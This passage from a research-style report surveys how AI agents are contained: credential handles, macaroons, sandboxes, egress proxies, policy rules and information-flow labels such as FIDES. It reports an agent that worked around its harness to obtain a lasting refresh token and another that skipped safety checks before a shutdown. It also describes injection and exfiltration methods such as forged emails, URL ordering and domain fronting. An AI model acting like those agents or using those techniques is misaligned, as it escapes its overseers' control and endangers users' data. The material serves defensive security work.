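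Kenney and colleagues tested their own product, in their own account, on a small sample of probes they chose themselves. Even if the probes had been independent random draws, 16 passes out of 16 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17% (at 95% confidence). They didn't test what happens when an approved service redirects a request to another address or when an attacker controls the approved service, and they didn't examine how the vault encrypts its contents. A vault also concentrates credentials in one place. They cite Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there.

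### What went wrong in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in customers' cloud systems and can repair them. After the agent had been in real use for a year, two of its engineers described four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led Microsoft to redesign it (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026, *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*).

In an early test, the agent was preparing a code change when its short-lived GitHub token expired. The harness was supposed to supply a new one, but its source code was on a disk that the agent could read. The agent worked out the login procedure from that code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens to its own files. One was a refresh token, which can be used to get more access tokens. Tokens expire to limit the harm if one is stolen, but here the expiry led the agent to acquire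 a longer-lasting credential.

Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a small virtual machine, separate from the harness, under the rule that the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them." Existing tools such as Git still request a credential in the usual way, but receive an opaque handle instead. The handle works only once, for a single tool call, destination and operation. A proxy outside the virtual machine checks these conditions and adds a short-lived credential to the request. If the agent is sending changes to one branch of a repository, a thief who copies the handle can't use it on another repository, or at all after the request is complete.

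This is stricter than a placeholder that stays valid for a whole session. It is also stricter than the approach in one passage of Microsoft's *Security overview*, a documentation page from June, where a separate service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. In another passage, the proxy attaches the token so that the tool's code never handles it. If the process holds a real token, hostile code there could copy it and use it until it expires, which takes about an hour for one common type.

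None of these designs protects a secret that reaches the agent as ordinary data, because no handle stands in for it. In another incident, the agent found a password or key that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the secret in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it, leaving copies where nobody would think to check when replacing the secret. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them, but it can only remove the secrets it detects.

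### Passing on less power

Attempts to keep credentials away from an agent can fail, so it also helps to make the credentials less useful to a thief. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's computer, the user's own credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine receives a token with fewer permissions that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's login. A thief could use the token only until it expires or is revoked, and only for what its permissions allow. Theft can still do harm, since software can make many requests in a few minutes.

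Narrow permissions matter more when agents give each other work. Suppose the invoice assistant can read and change all supplier records and asks a second agent to check Novak's address. If the assistant passes on its own token, the second agent can change every supplier's bank details. Under OAuth, as *AIP* (2026) points out, only the server that issues tokens can narrow them, so the assistant would have to request a narrower token each time it delegated a task.

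Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The records service has a secret key K and issues the assistant a macaroon with the code s₀. The assistant then adds two restrictions, called caveats:

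- s₀ = HMAC(K, "request 123")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = Novak")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

The assistant passes on the three pieces of text and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁. The second agent can add another restriction by using s₂ as the next key. It can't remove the read-only restriction, because it would need s₁ and can't calculate that from s₂. When the macaroon arrives with a request, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the final code with the macaroon's. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat, so adding a looser one such as "supplier = anyone" doesn't widen access.

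A macaroon is still a bearer credential, so a thief can use it within its limits. Birgisson and colleagues suggest making it last only seconds, tying it to one network address, or requiring fresh approval from another service. Checking the chain requires the secret K, so the design works best within one organisation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., 2026) proposes delegation tokens for AI agents based on either macaroons or Biscuits, a similar design whose tokens can be verified with a public key.

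*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. In its example, a user asks for the salary of the person who leads Project Phoenix. A central server compares the question with descriptions of the available permissions and issues the coordinating agent a macaroon that covers only project and personnel records. The coordinating agent makes a copy restricted to projects and gives it to a second agent. This agent finds that the leader is Sara, but it never has the power to read salaries. The coordinating agent then makes another copy of its original macaroon, restricted to personnel records, and gives it to a third agent, which looks up Sara's salary.

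Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for OAuth's token exchange. The difference matters little at present because the average request took 10.8 seconds, about 10 of which were spent on the language model. Each service also still relies on the central server to check the macaroon before acting. Choosing the right permissions is a bigger practical concern. With more than 3,100 to choose from, the server missed at least one that the task needed in about 9% of test cases.

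Veski and colleagues assume that a model may go wrong but that the code around it adds the restrictions correctly. If the model decided what to pass on, a hijacked one could hand over everything it had. In *Bounded Agents*, software outside the model computes the restrictions at every step. Each new agent gets only the resources and actions that both its role and the delegating agent's permissions allow, and it inherits every prohibition. The paper proves that the damage an agent can do never grows from one agent in the chain to the next. The proof requires each new agent to inherit the record of how much of the damage budget has been used. If a session may change 100 records and has changed 60, a new agent must start with 40, not a fresh 100. A macaroon alone can't ensure this, because anyone can copy it and the copies don't share a count, so something outside the agents has to keep the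 total.

### What a hidden key can still do

*Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar*, a guide from the cloud computing company Modal, notes that code in the sandbox never sees the key but can still use it for any number of calls. If a coding agent follows an injected document's instructions to delete every file in a repository and send the result to GitHub, the proxy will add a valid token to that request.

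Kenney and colleagues estimated various risks with and without a vault, scoring each as likelihood times impact, up to a maximum of 25. These scores are their own judgements, not measurements. The risk from a user pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a vault doesn't narrow what a valid key allows.

One of Microsoft's four incidents involved no stolen or exposed credential. The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its resources, but the logging service failed after it had finished only three. The agent recalled an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It used a valid route and had the authority to shut the machine down, so keeping the credential secret could not have prevented the mistake.

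## How can network and file access be controlled from outside?

A vault keeps keys out of the sandbox, but code in the sandbox can still read any file and contact any server that its environment allows. Suppose the invoice assistant also runs programs on a bookkeeper's laptop. A hostile email could get it to read the payroll folder and upload the contents without stealing a key. Developers try to prevent this by isolating the code that an agent runs and controlling the limited file and network access it needs for its work.

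### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

To open a file or network connection, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the computer's own kernel they expose to hostile code.

The lightest method is a process sandbox. The operating system starts a command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them. macOS includes a tool for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, developers often combine bubblewrap, which limits the files a program can see or change, with seccomp, which blocks selected system calls. Anthropic acknowledges that the command still shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in that kernel could let the command escape the sandbox.

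An attacker may not need such a flaw, because Claude Code's sandbox, like the one in Codex, doesn't cover every tool. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) run directly on the user's machine.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but ordinary containers share the computer's kernel. Google's *Deploying Secure AI Agents on GKE* describes them as often insufficient for model-written code. Google's open-source program gVisor adds a layer between the container and the kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the kernel. Hostile code would normally have to exploit gVisor and then the system underneath to break out.

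A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides a computer's hardware among virtual machines, separates each one from the host computer. Code that takes over the kernel inside the machine still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in a channel connecting the machine to the host, to reach the host. Anthropic relies on this separation in Cowork. Pluto Security, a security company, found that the agent's background program ran as root, the Linux account with full privileges, and that other protections inside the machine were relaxed. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists for the machine, two would still hold if the agent gained root access.

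### Openings for files

An agent that edits spreadsheets needs access to them, so someone has to mount their folder, which makes it visible inside the sandbox. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The third mode prevents the agent from deleting files, but the agent can presumably still overwrite their contents.

Mounting a folder limits an agent to that folder only if the software checks each file's location correctly. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another place on the disk. Suppose the bookkeeper mounts a folder called Invoices that contains a link to Payroll. If the software checks the location before following the link, it approves a path inside Invoices and then opens a file in Payroll. Anthropic therefore advises following the link before checking the path. An agent could exploit a mistake in this check even if the kernel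 and hypervisor had no flaws.

Write access inside the sandbox can also cause harm outside it. Git can run scripts stored in a project's hidden .git folder, and they run with the full permissions of whoever uses Git next. An agent that can change those scripts could plant a command that the user later triggers. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex makes this folder and two folders that hold agent settings read-only, even inside a project that the agent may otherwise edit.

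Settings files matter because software may act on them before the user has agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three such vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In the most direct case, an attacker put a hook in a project's settings file. When a developer downloaded and opened the project, Claude Code ran the hook before asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic now delays reading these settings until the user has answered.

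### Making the proxy the only way out

An egress proxy outside the sandbox usually controls network access, forwarding permitted connections and refusing the rest. The proxy offers no protection if code in the sandbox can reach the internet another way. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code's sandbox allows only one connection, to the proxy.

*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes an attempt to block network access that fell short. When Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let the agent do anything. He wanted a sandbox that users could install without an administrator's permission, which ruled out Windows Firewall. His prototype instead changed the settings programs use to reach the internet, so their traffic went to a dead address. It also placed fake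 copies of some connection programs where the system would find them before the real ones.

Most ordinary tools then failed to connect, as intended. But Wiesen called these settings "advisory" because a program could ignore them and open a connection itself. Hostile code would do this deliberately, and some harmless programs would do it because of how they were written.

The final version does require an administrator's permission during set-up. It creates a separate Windows account for the agent's commands, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. To reach the internet, a program would have to get past the firewall or be started under a different account. The separate account lets the firewall restrict the agent without restricting the user. Narrower firewall rules couldn't do this, since a rule blocking Python, for instance, would have blocked it for both.

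### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has used all three kinds of isolation, in products for different users. The table gives the designs as Anthropic described them in May 2026, with Cowork in its original form. It lists the worst-case damage if the isolation holds.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
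| What the agent's code can reach | Files in the current session | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, no network by default | Mounted folders and approved network destinations |
| Who approves exceptions | Nobody | The user | Nobody during a task; the user chooses the folders, within limits an administrator can set |
| Worst-case damage | Loss of the session's files | A ruined project, plus a leak of any readable file if a network route is open | Loss or leak of everything in the mounted folders |

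Connectors to services such as email add to the damage in every column.

Claude.ai runs code in a server-side container, not on the user's computer. The main danger is that hostile code breaks out of the container and reaches Anthropic's systems or another customer's data, so Anthropic focused its preparation mostly on conventional server security. The agent is less useful in this setup because it has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's own files.

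Anthropic says the worst case for Claude Code is limited to the "local workspace", meaning the project folder. That is accurate for changes to files but too narrow for leaks, because the sandbox by default lets Claude read files far outside the project. In Anthropic's February phishing exercise, the cloud credentials were in their own folder. A sandbox with these defaults would have let Claude read them, and only the block on network access would have stopped it from sending them out.

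A Claude Code user can lift that block. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get a command run without those restrictions. Anthropic accepted this risk because most Claude Code users are developers who can judge what a command will do. It doesn't expect the office workers who use Cowork to recognise that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every file ending in .tmp in the current folder and its subfolders. In Cowork's original design, no component outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so an attacker could not obtain one through persuasion.

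### Why Cowork's loop left the virtual machine

The original Cowork ran everything, including the agent's loop, inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now answer when the virtual machine is down, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says Claude's file and web tools also keep working.

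Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, outside the machine. They were hard to audit inside it and tended to break when it was updated, and some had to run outside anyway to reach a local database. Anthropic now treats them like other software a user installs, and a company's administrators can turn them off.

According to Anthropic, moving the loop had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. This is convincing for shell commands and programs that Claude writes, but less so for the file and web tools, which now run directly on the computer behind a permission system in Anthropic's own software. Before the move, a hijacked file tool would have had to get past the virtual machine to reach an unmounted folder. Now a mistake in the permission system could be enough.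 Anthropic's experience suggests this matters, because established tools such as hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable across its products, while a proxy it wrote itself failed.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, with both the agent loop and the code it runs in a temporary sandbox. On the individual Pro and Max plans, only tasks that began on the user's device before October 6, 2026 still run there. All traffic leaving the cloud sandbox goes through a proxy that code inside can't reconfigure or bypass. Claude has to request files on the user's computer through the desktop app, which covers only the folders the user has connected. Software checks each request against the user's permissions.

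This isolates the loop again without making Cowork depend on a virtual machine on the user's laptop, but any local file that Claude opens is processed on Anthropic's servers. In both versions, companies' security software still can't monitor activity inside the sandbox, a problem they raised early on. Administrators can export event logs, but Anthropic concedes that logs retrieved afterwards are no substitute for live monitoring.

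### What an egress rule can specify

A coding agent often has to download software from GitHub, and the simplest rule that permits this is to allow connections to GitHub's domain. But the same domain accepts uploads, so the agent could also send the company's source code to an attacker's repository or post it in a public comment.

Anthropic used to think of its allowlist, the list of approved destinations, as a filter. After an outsider reported that files could leave Cowork through an approved address, the company began describing the list as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves every function available there. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset allowlist for the cloud version of Codex, containing about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. Several of them, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft's Azure, host material for anyone who opens an account,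 though none looks suspicious.

A rule can also limit a web request's method, which indicates whether the request fetches or submits data. Codex's cloud version can restrict an agent to three methods that don't normally submit anything. In one of OpenAI's example attacks, a bug report tells the agent to run a command that posts details of the latest code change to an outside server. The restriction would stop that attack, but it wouldn't stop every leak, because a request to fetch a page includes the page's full address. If a hijacked agent requests a page on the attacker's site and adds the payroll total to the end of the address, the attacker can read the total in the site's logs.

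Limiting which account can be used helps when the company and an attacker both use the same service. Cowork's code has to contact Anthropic's servers, but those servers accept requests from all customers, who can include an attacker. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes on a request only if it carries that machine's own session token, so a request with the attacker's key fails. OpenAI (2026) requires its employees to sign in to Codex through the company's workspace, which serves a related purpose. But this rule wouldn't by itself stop a program in the sandbox from sending someone else's key to the same address.

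These finer rules require a proxy that can read the traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, and Claude Code's default proxy doesn't decrypt it. Anthropic says the proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies, so it can't check the method, account or content. Code may reach a forbidden host through domain fronting, in which a program shows the proxy an approved name and puts a different one inside the encrypted request. A proxy that decrypts traffic can detect this, but every password and document then passes through it unencrypted, so it needs strong protection.

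OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough to protect users' data, partly because a link on a trusted site can redirect to a hostile one. OpenAI instead checks each address against an index of public web pages, gathered by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An agent can load an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. An address with a user's payroll total on the end almost certainly isn't in the index, so the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

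An agent can leak data even through public addresses, by visiting them in a particular order. Suppose an attacker publishes 32 pages and waits for the crawler to index them. Each visit to one of the 32 pages conveys 5 bits of information, so 26 visits could reveal a 128-bit key. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, but acknowledges that some data could still leak. Visiting all 32 pages once each could still convey about 118 bits through their order. Limiting the number of visits is more effective here, since an agent that could visit only three of the pages could reveal only about 15 bits.

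GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents to maintain code without a person watching. It limits which operations the agents can perform, what content they can submit and how many changes they can make. While an agent is working, it can read from GitHub but can only queue changes. After it finishes, ordinary software checks whether each change is of a permitted type and whether there are too many, for instance more than three pull requests (proposals to change the code). The software also removes secrets and unwanted content such as web links. Because these checks run after the agent has stopped, it can't reword a refused change and try again in the same run.

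### Where other developers agree and differ

OpenAI and Anthropic set nearly the same defaults on users' computers. OpenAI's Codex can read files almost anywhere and write in the project folder, but it can't use the network unless the user allows it. OpenAI also lets a second model review requests to go beyond these limits, and administrators can impose rules that users can't override. In its own offices, OpenAI allows network access to a few known destinations, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

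Codex and Cowork differ in their use of virtual machines. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that Microsoft supplies, and judged it a much stronger barrier. He rejected it because Codex has to work with the user's actual project and tools, and because the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. The first reason matters less for Cowork, which mostly works with a folder of documents.

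In the cloud, isolation doesn't have to fit around a user's existing tools, and the designs are more alike. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes an OpenAI service that keeps the agent's loop outside the container and sends all outgoing traffic through a central proxy. Codex's cloud version also splits the work into two phases. Set-up scripts first install software, using the internet and any secrets they need. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the internet before the agent starts. This protects the secrets without a vault, but an agent that needs a secret during a task won't have it.

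Google sells a sandbox service to companies that run their own agents. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) describes its support for gVisor and for network rules that block all traffic not expressly allowed. Instead of gVisor, customers can use Kata Containers, which put each container in a small virtual machine. To avoid long waits, Google keeps prepared sandboxes on standby and supplies 90% of them within 200 milliseconds.

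GitHub runs its coding agent in a container inside a virtual machine. It gives the agent read-only access to the machine's whole file system, but covers selected folders with empty ones. A coding agent needs compilers and many other programs, and installing them again in the container would have meant opening the firewall to more sites. With this setup, the agent can use the machine's tools without being able to change them, but it can also read anything sensitive in a folder that nobody thought to cover.

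Microsoft wants developers to write their rules once and choose the isolation for each job. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced process sandboxes for coding agents and separate Windows sessions for agents that work for long periods alongside the user. Each session has its own account, so a company can distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. Microsoft also planned small virtual machines for riskier work, citing research on models' growing ability to escape sandboxes.

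The early version of the system, MXC, that Microsoft released in June offered much less protection than the company had announced. Microsoft warned developers that some of the rules MXC generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The Windows version couldn't yet restrict network access by host name, so a developer who wanted an allowlist had to supply a separate proxy.

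## How can a program decide which requests to allow?

A sandbox limits the files and servers an agent can reach, but a company still has to control what the agent does with the tools it needs. The invoice assistant must be able to request payments, so a program has to separate good payment requests from bad ones. The program can check each request against fixed rules and can also track where the information behind the request came from.

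### Fixed rules

AgentCore, a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes a policy engine, which is a program that checks requests against written rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the engine works in a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. The gateway blocks every call unless a rule permits it. AWS says a security team can write the rules without changing the agent's code.

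Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for rules about which requests to allow. The example rule lets a user with the role "refund-agent" call the refund tool if the amount is below 200. It sets no minimum, so it would permit a refund of minus 500 unless another check refused it. It also applies to each request separately, so fifty refunds of 199 would all pass. AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, for rules that cover several requests. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* mentions limits on rate, the order of steps and cumulative effects.

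A limit on the monthly total matters a great deal for the invoice assistant. If the company caps each payment at 5,000 euros and allows 60 payments a month, a hostile agent could still request 300,000 euros a month, more than the account holds. Capping the monthly total at 75,000 euros leaves room for the usual 60,000 and prevents most of the possible loss.

A rule that depends on earlier requests works reliably only if the record of those requests is accurate. If the bank makes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, the record may not include that payment, as Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) point out in *APPA*. A rule against paying an invoice twice would then allow a second payment, unless each payment carries a unique reference that lets the bank recognise the repeat.

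Rules of this kind can't tell some legitimate requests from fraudulent ones. Suppose the assistant can also update suppliers' account numbers. On Monday, a clerk who has phoned Novak types in a new number, and the assistant requests the change. On Tuesday, a forged email leads the assistant to request a change to a different number. Both requests name the same tool and the same supplier, and both numbers have a valid format. Comparing them with the number on file doesn't help, because both requests are meant to replace it. The program could refuse all such changes or send them all to a person, but to tell the two apart, it needs information about where each number came from.

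### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control tracks where data came from by labelling it. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every piece of data gets an integrity label and a secrecy label. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an attacker could have influenced the data and "trusted" otherwise. The secrecy label is "public" or "secret".

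The labels are ordered from less to more restricted, written ⊑, so trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. They form four pairs, with (trusted, public) at the bottom and (untrusted, secret) at the top. Neither (trusted, secret) nor (untrusted, public) ranks above the other, because the secret label restricts where data may go and the untrusted label restricts what it may influence. Mathematicians call this kind of order a lattice.

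When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. This is the least restricted label that is at least as restricted as both. For example:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A summary based on the company's private accounts and a stranger's email may reveal private information, and the stranger may have influenced what the summary says, so both restrictions apply.

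A secrecy label can also be a list of the people who may read the data. The join then keeps only the people on both lists. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. He has one email from Priya with a preview of the quarterly sales, and another from Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex, which prevents a leak even though nobody is attacking the system. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

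Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, a consequential action such as a payment may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. Under the secrecy policy, data may go to a recipient only if that recipient may read it. The secrecy policy limits what an attacker can learn from a prompt injection but doesn't prevent the injection itself.

Labels spread quickly through an agent's conversation. Nobody can reliably tell which words led a model to make a request, so the program assumes that all of them did. It gives the request the join of the labels of everything the model has read. In simplified form, the agent loop becomes:

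```
conversation = [user's request]
label = (trusted, public)
repeat:
    reply = model(conversation)
    if reply is a final answer: return it
    if the policy forbids this request under label:
        add "refused" to conversation
    else:
        result, result_label = run(request)
        add result to conversation
        label = label ⊔ result_label
```

With four labels, the conversation's label can rise at most twice and never falls. Once the model reads one supplier's email, the conversation is untrusted and the program refuses every later payment. This stops the forged email from triggering a payment, but it also makes the invoice assistant useless because it can no longer pay real invoices.

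### Keeping untrusted text out of the conversation

FIDES gets around this by storing restricted results in variables. The model sees only a name, such as #email, which it can pass to another tool. The last two lines of the loop change to:

```
        if result_label ⊑ label:
            add result to conversation
        else:
            x = new variable name
            memory[x] = (result, result_label)
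            add x to conversation
```

The conversation's label no longer changes. When the model uses a variable in a later request, the program fills in the stored value and its label before checking the policy. The choice of action can therefore be trusted even when an argument is not, and the policy can treat the two differently. A rule for sending messages might require a trusted recipient but accept any text as the message. FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would raise the label, so the model may see an email's date but not its subject or body.

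The assistant can forward an email without seeing its text, but to pay an invoice it needs the number and amount inside. FIDES has a second model read the text. This approach comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a privileged model that makes the plan and uses the tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers also go into variables, so the privileged model never reads them.

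In FIDES, the planning model can also require the quarantined model's answer to have a fixed type, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number. As the quarantined model writes, the software blocks any output that doesn't fit the type. An attacker's text can still change the answer from yes to no, but it can't pass an instruction along. FIDES includes the type in the label and orders types by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds 1 bit, a choice among eight options holds 3 bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A company could then allow the planning model to make a payment after seeing an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not after seeing untrusted free text.

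A value of the right type can still be false, as Kravchenko and colleagues point out. If the question is whether the manager has approved a payment, an attacker needs to falsify only one bit. Short text may not be safe either. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to let a coding agent see names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documents. He wonders whether a name like `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which hints at a command that deletes files, would be safe.

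### One email, from arrival to payment

Suppose a clerk tells the invoice assistant to pay the invoice in Novak's latest email. The email contains invoice 2217 for 1,480 euros, but someone has broken into Novak's mailbox and added a line giving a new bank account. The table tracks the integrity labels.

| Step | New data | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk makes the request | The clerk's instruction | Trusted | Trusted |
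| 2. The assistant fetches the email | #email | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 3. The quarantined model extracts two numbers | #invoice and #amount | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 4. The assistant looks up Novak in the company's records | Account number on file | Trusted | Trusted |
| 5. The assistant requests the payment | – | – | Trusted |

The company's payment policy requires the decision to pay and the account number to come from trusted sources. The invoice number and amount can be untrusted, since they have to come from the supplier, but a fixed rule checks them against the purchase order. Both match, so the program pays 1,480 euros to Novak's real account without the planning model having seen the attacker's line.

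Either of two small changes to the plan would make the program refuse the payment. If the assistant has the quarantined model extract the account number from the email as well, the program refuses because that number is untrusted. If the planning model opens #email and reads it directly, the whole conversation becomes untrusted. The program then refuses even a correct payment to the account on file unless a person approves it, because the attacker's text might have prompted the payment.

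The result depends heavily on how the company words its policy. Costa and colleagues used a looser rule for sending money in their experiments, which checked the label on the choice to pay but ignored the labels on the arguments. That rule would have allowed a payment to the account number from the email. Calling the choice to pay "trusted" also assumes that the planning model is not misaligned.

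Labels also don't track what an agent reveals through its choices. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that if two sets of stored data differ only in their secrets, running the same sequence of tool calls on each produces the same public data. The calls therefore don't copy a secret into a public place, but the secret may have affected which calls the agent made. Suppose the assistant pays Novak early only when the account holds more than 100,000 euros. It never sends Novak the balance, but Novak can learn something about it from the payment date. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read a secret.

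Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show how an outsider can exploit such choices. The outsider asks an agent to clean up a page that mixes real and invented personal details, and can tell which details are real because the agent refuses to delete them. Their defence, FlowSeal, checks every attempt to write or share data, using a separate model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. On a working agent connected to Gmail and Notion, leaks of this kind fell from 34.7% with a defence that relied on a model's judgement to zero with FlowSeal. Across all their tests, between 0 and 3.3% of the protected items still leaked. FlowSeal covers some leaks that FIDES doesn't, but it can't offer the same kind of guarantee because the separate model can make mistakes.

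### How well does FIDES work?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They paired each task with every attack in the same setting. The attacks were instructions, hidden in the data, to make particular tool calls. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks. With its policies switched off, FIDES let 21 through, because the model could still open the variables and follow instructions it found there. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped them all. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found no real injection. The scoring can count a tool call as a success even when the policy blocks it.

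This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but the test was favourable in two ways. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company labelling its own data won't know in advance where attackers will hide their text. The attacks also tried to trigger tool calls, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks that only change a value, such as an account number.

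The next table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, as an average over the four settings.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic agent with labels and checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that with policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16 points more using OpenAI's reasoning model o1. These are relative gains of about 19% and 37%. They also write that with checks off, the extra machinery lowers task completion by only 6.3 points, but that figure applies only to o1. With GPT-4o, the loss was 23.7 points, because that model often mixed up variables or failed to use the quarantined model. Neither loss includes the tasks that the policies block. A company moving from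 an unprotected agent to FIDES with its policies on would have seen task completion fall from 84% to 61% with o1, and from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o.

An action can satisfy the policy and still be a bad idea. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES showed the model the dates and amounts but hid the descriptions, which were untrusted. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without access to the payment's description. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

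#### Results from 2026

Newer models make better use of the same design. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), mostly the same Microsoft team, ran AgentDojo with GPT-5 in a follow-up paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They object to comparing a restricted agent with an unrestricted one, since real products usually ask the user to approve risky actions. So they counted how many approvals each design needed.

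| Design, using GPT-5 | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia is a version of FIDES that gives the model information about the labels and policies, so the model can plan around them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text before the model reads it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort but makes a single mistake more harmful, because a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email has marked it as trusted.

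In the AgentDojo comparison, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would reject any harmful request that came up for approval, rather than measuring attacks. They measured attacks in a separate test of an agent that used simulated websites, with four older OpenAI models. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. However, the tasks were easy for this design because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, so it never needed to read the hidden text.

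AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to test a defence on the best models. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out because frontier models resist its attacks without any defence. The attacks can still succeed against smaller models. *NOMOS* (Yu, 2026) reports that they succeeded 35 to 47% of the time in the banking tasks against an undefended model with 26 billion parameters.

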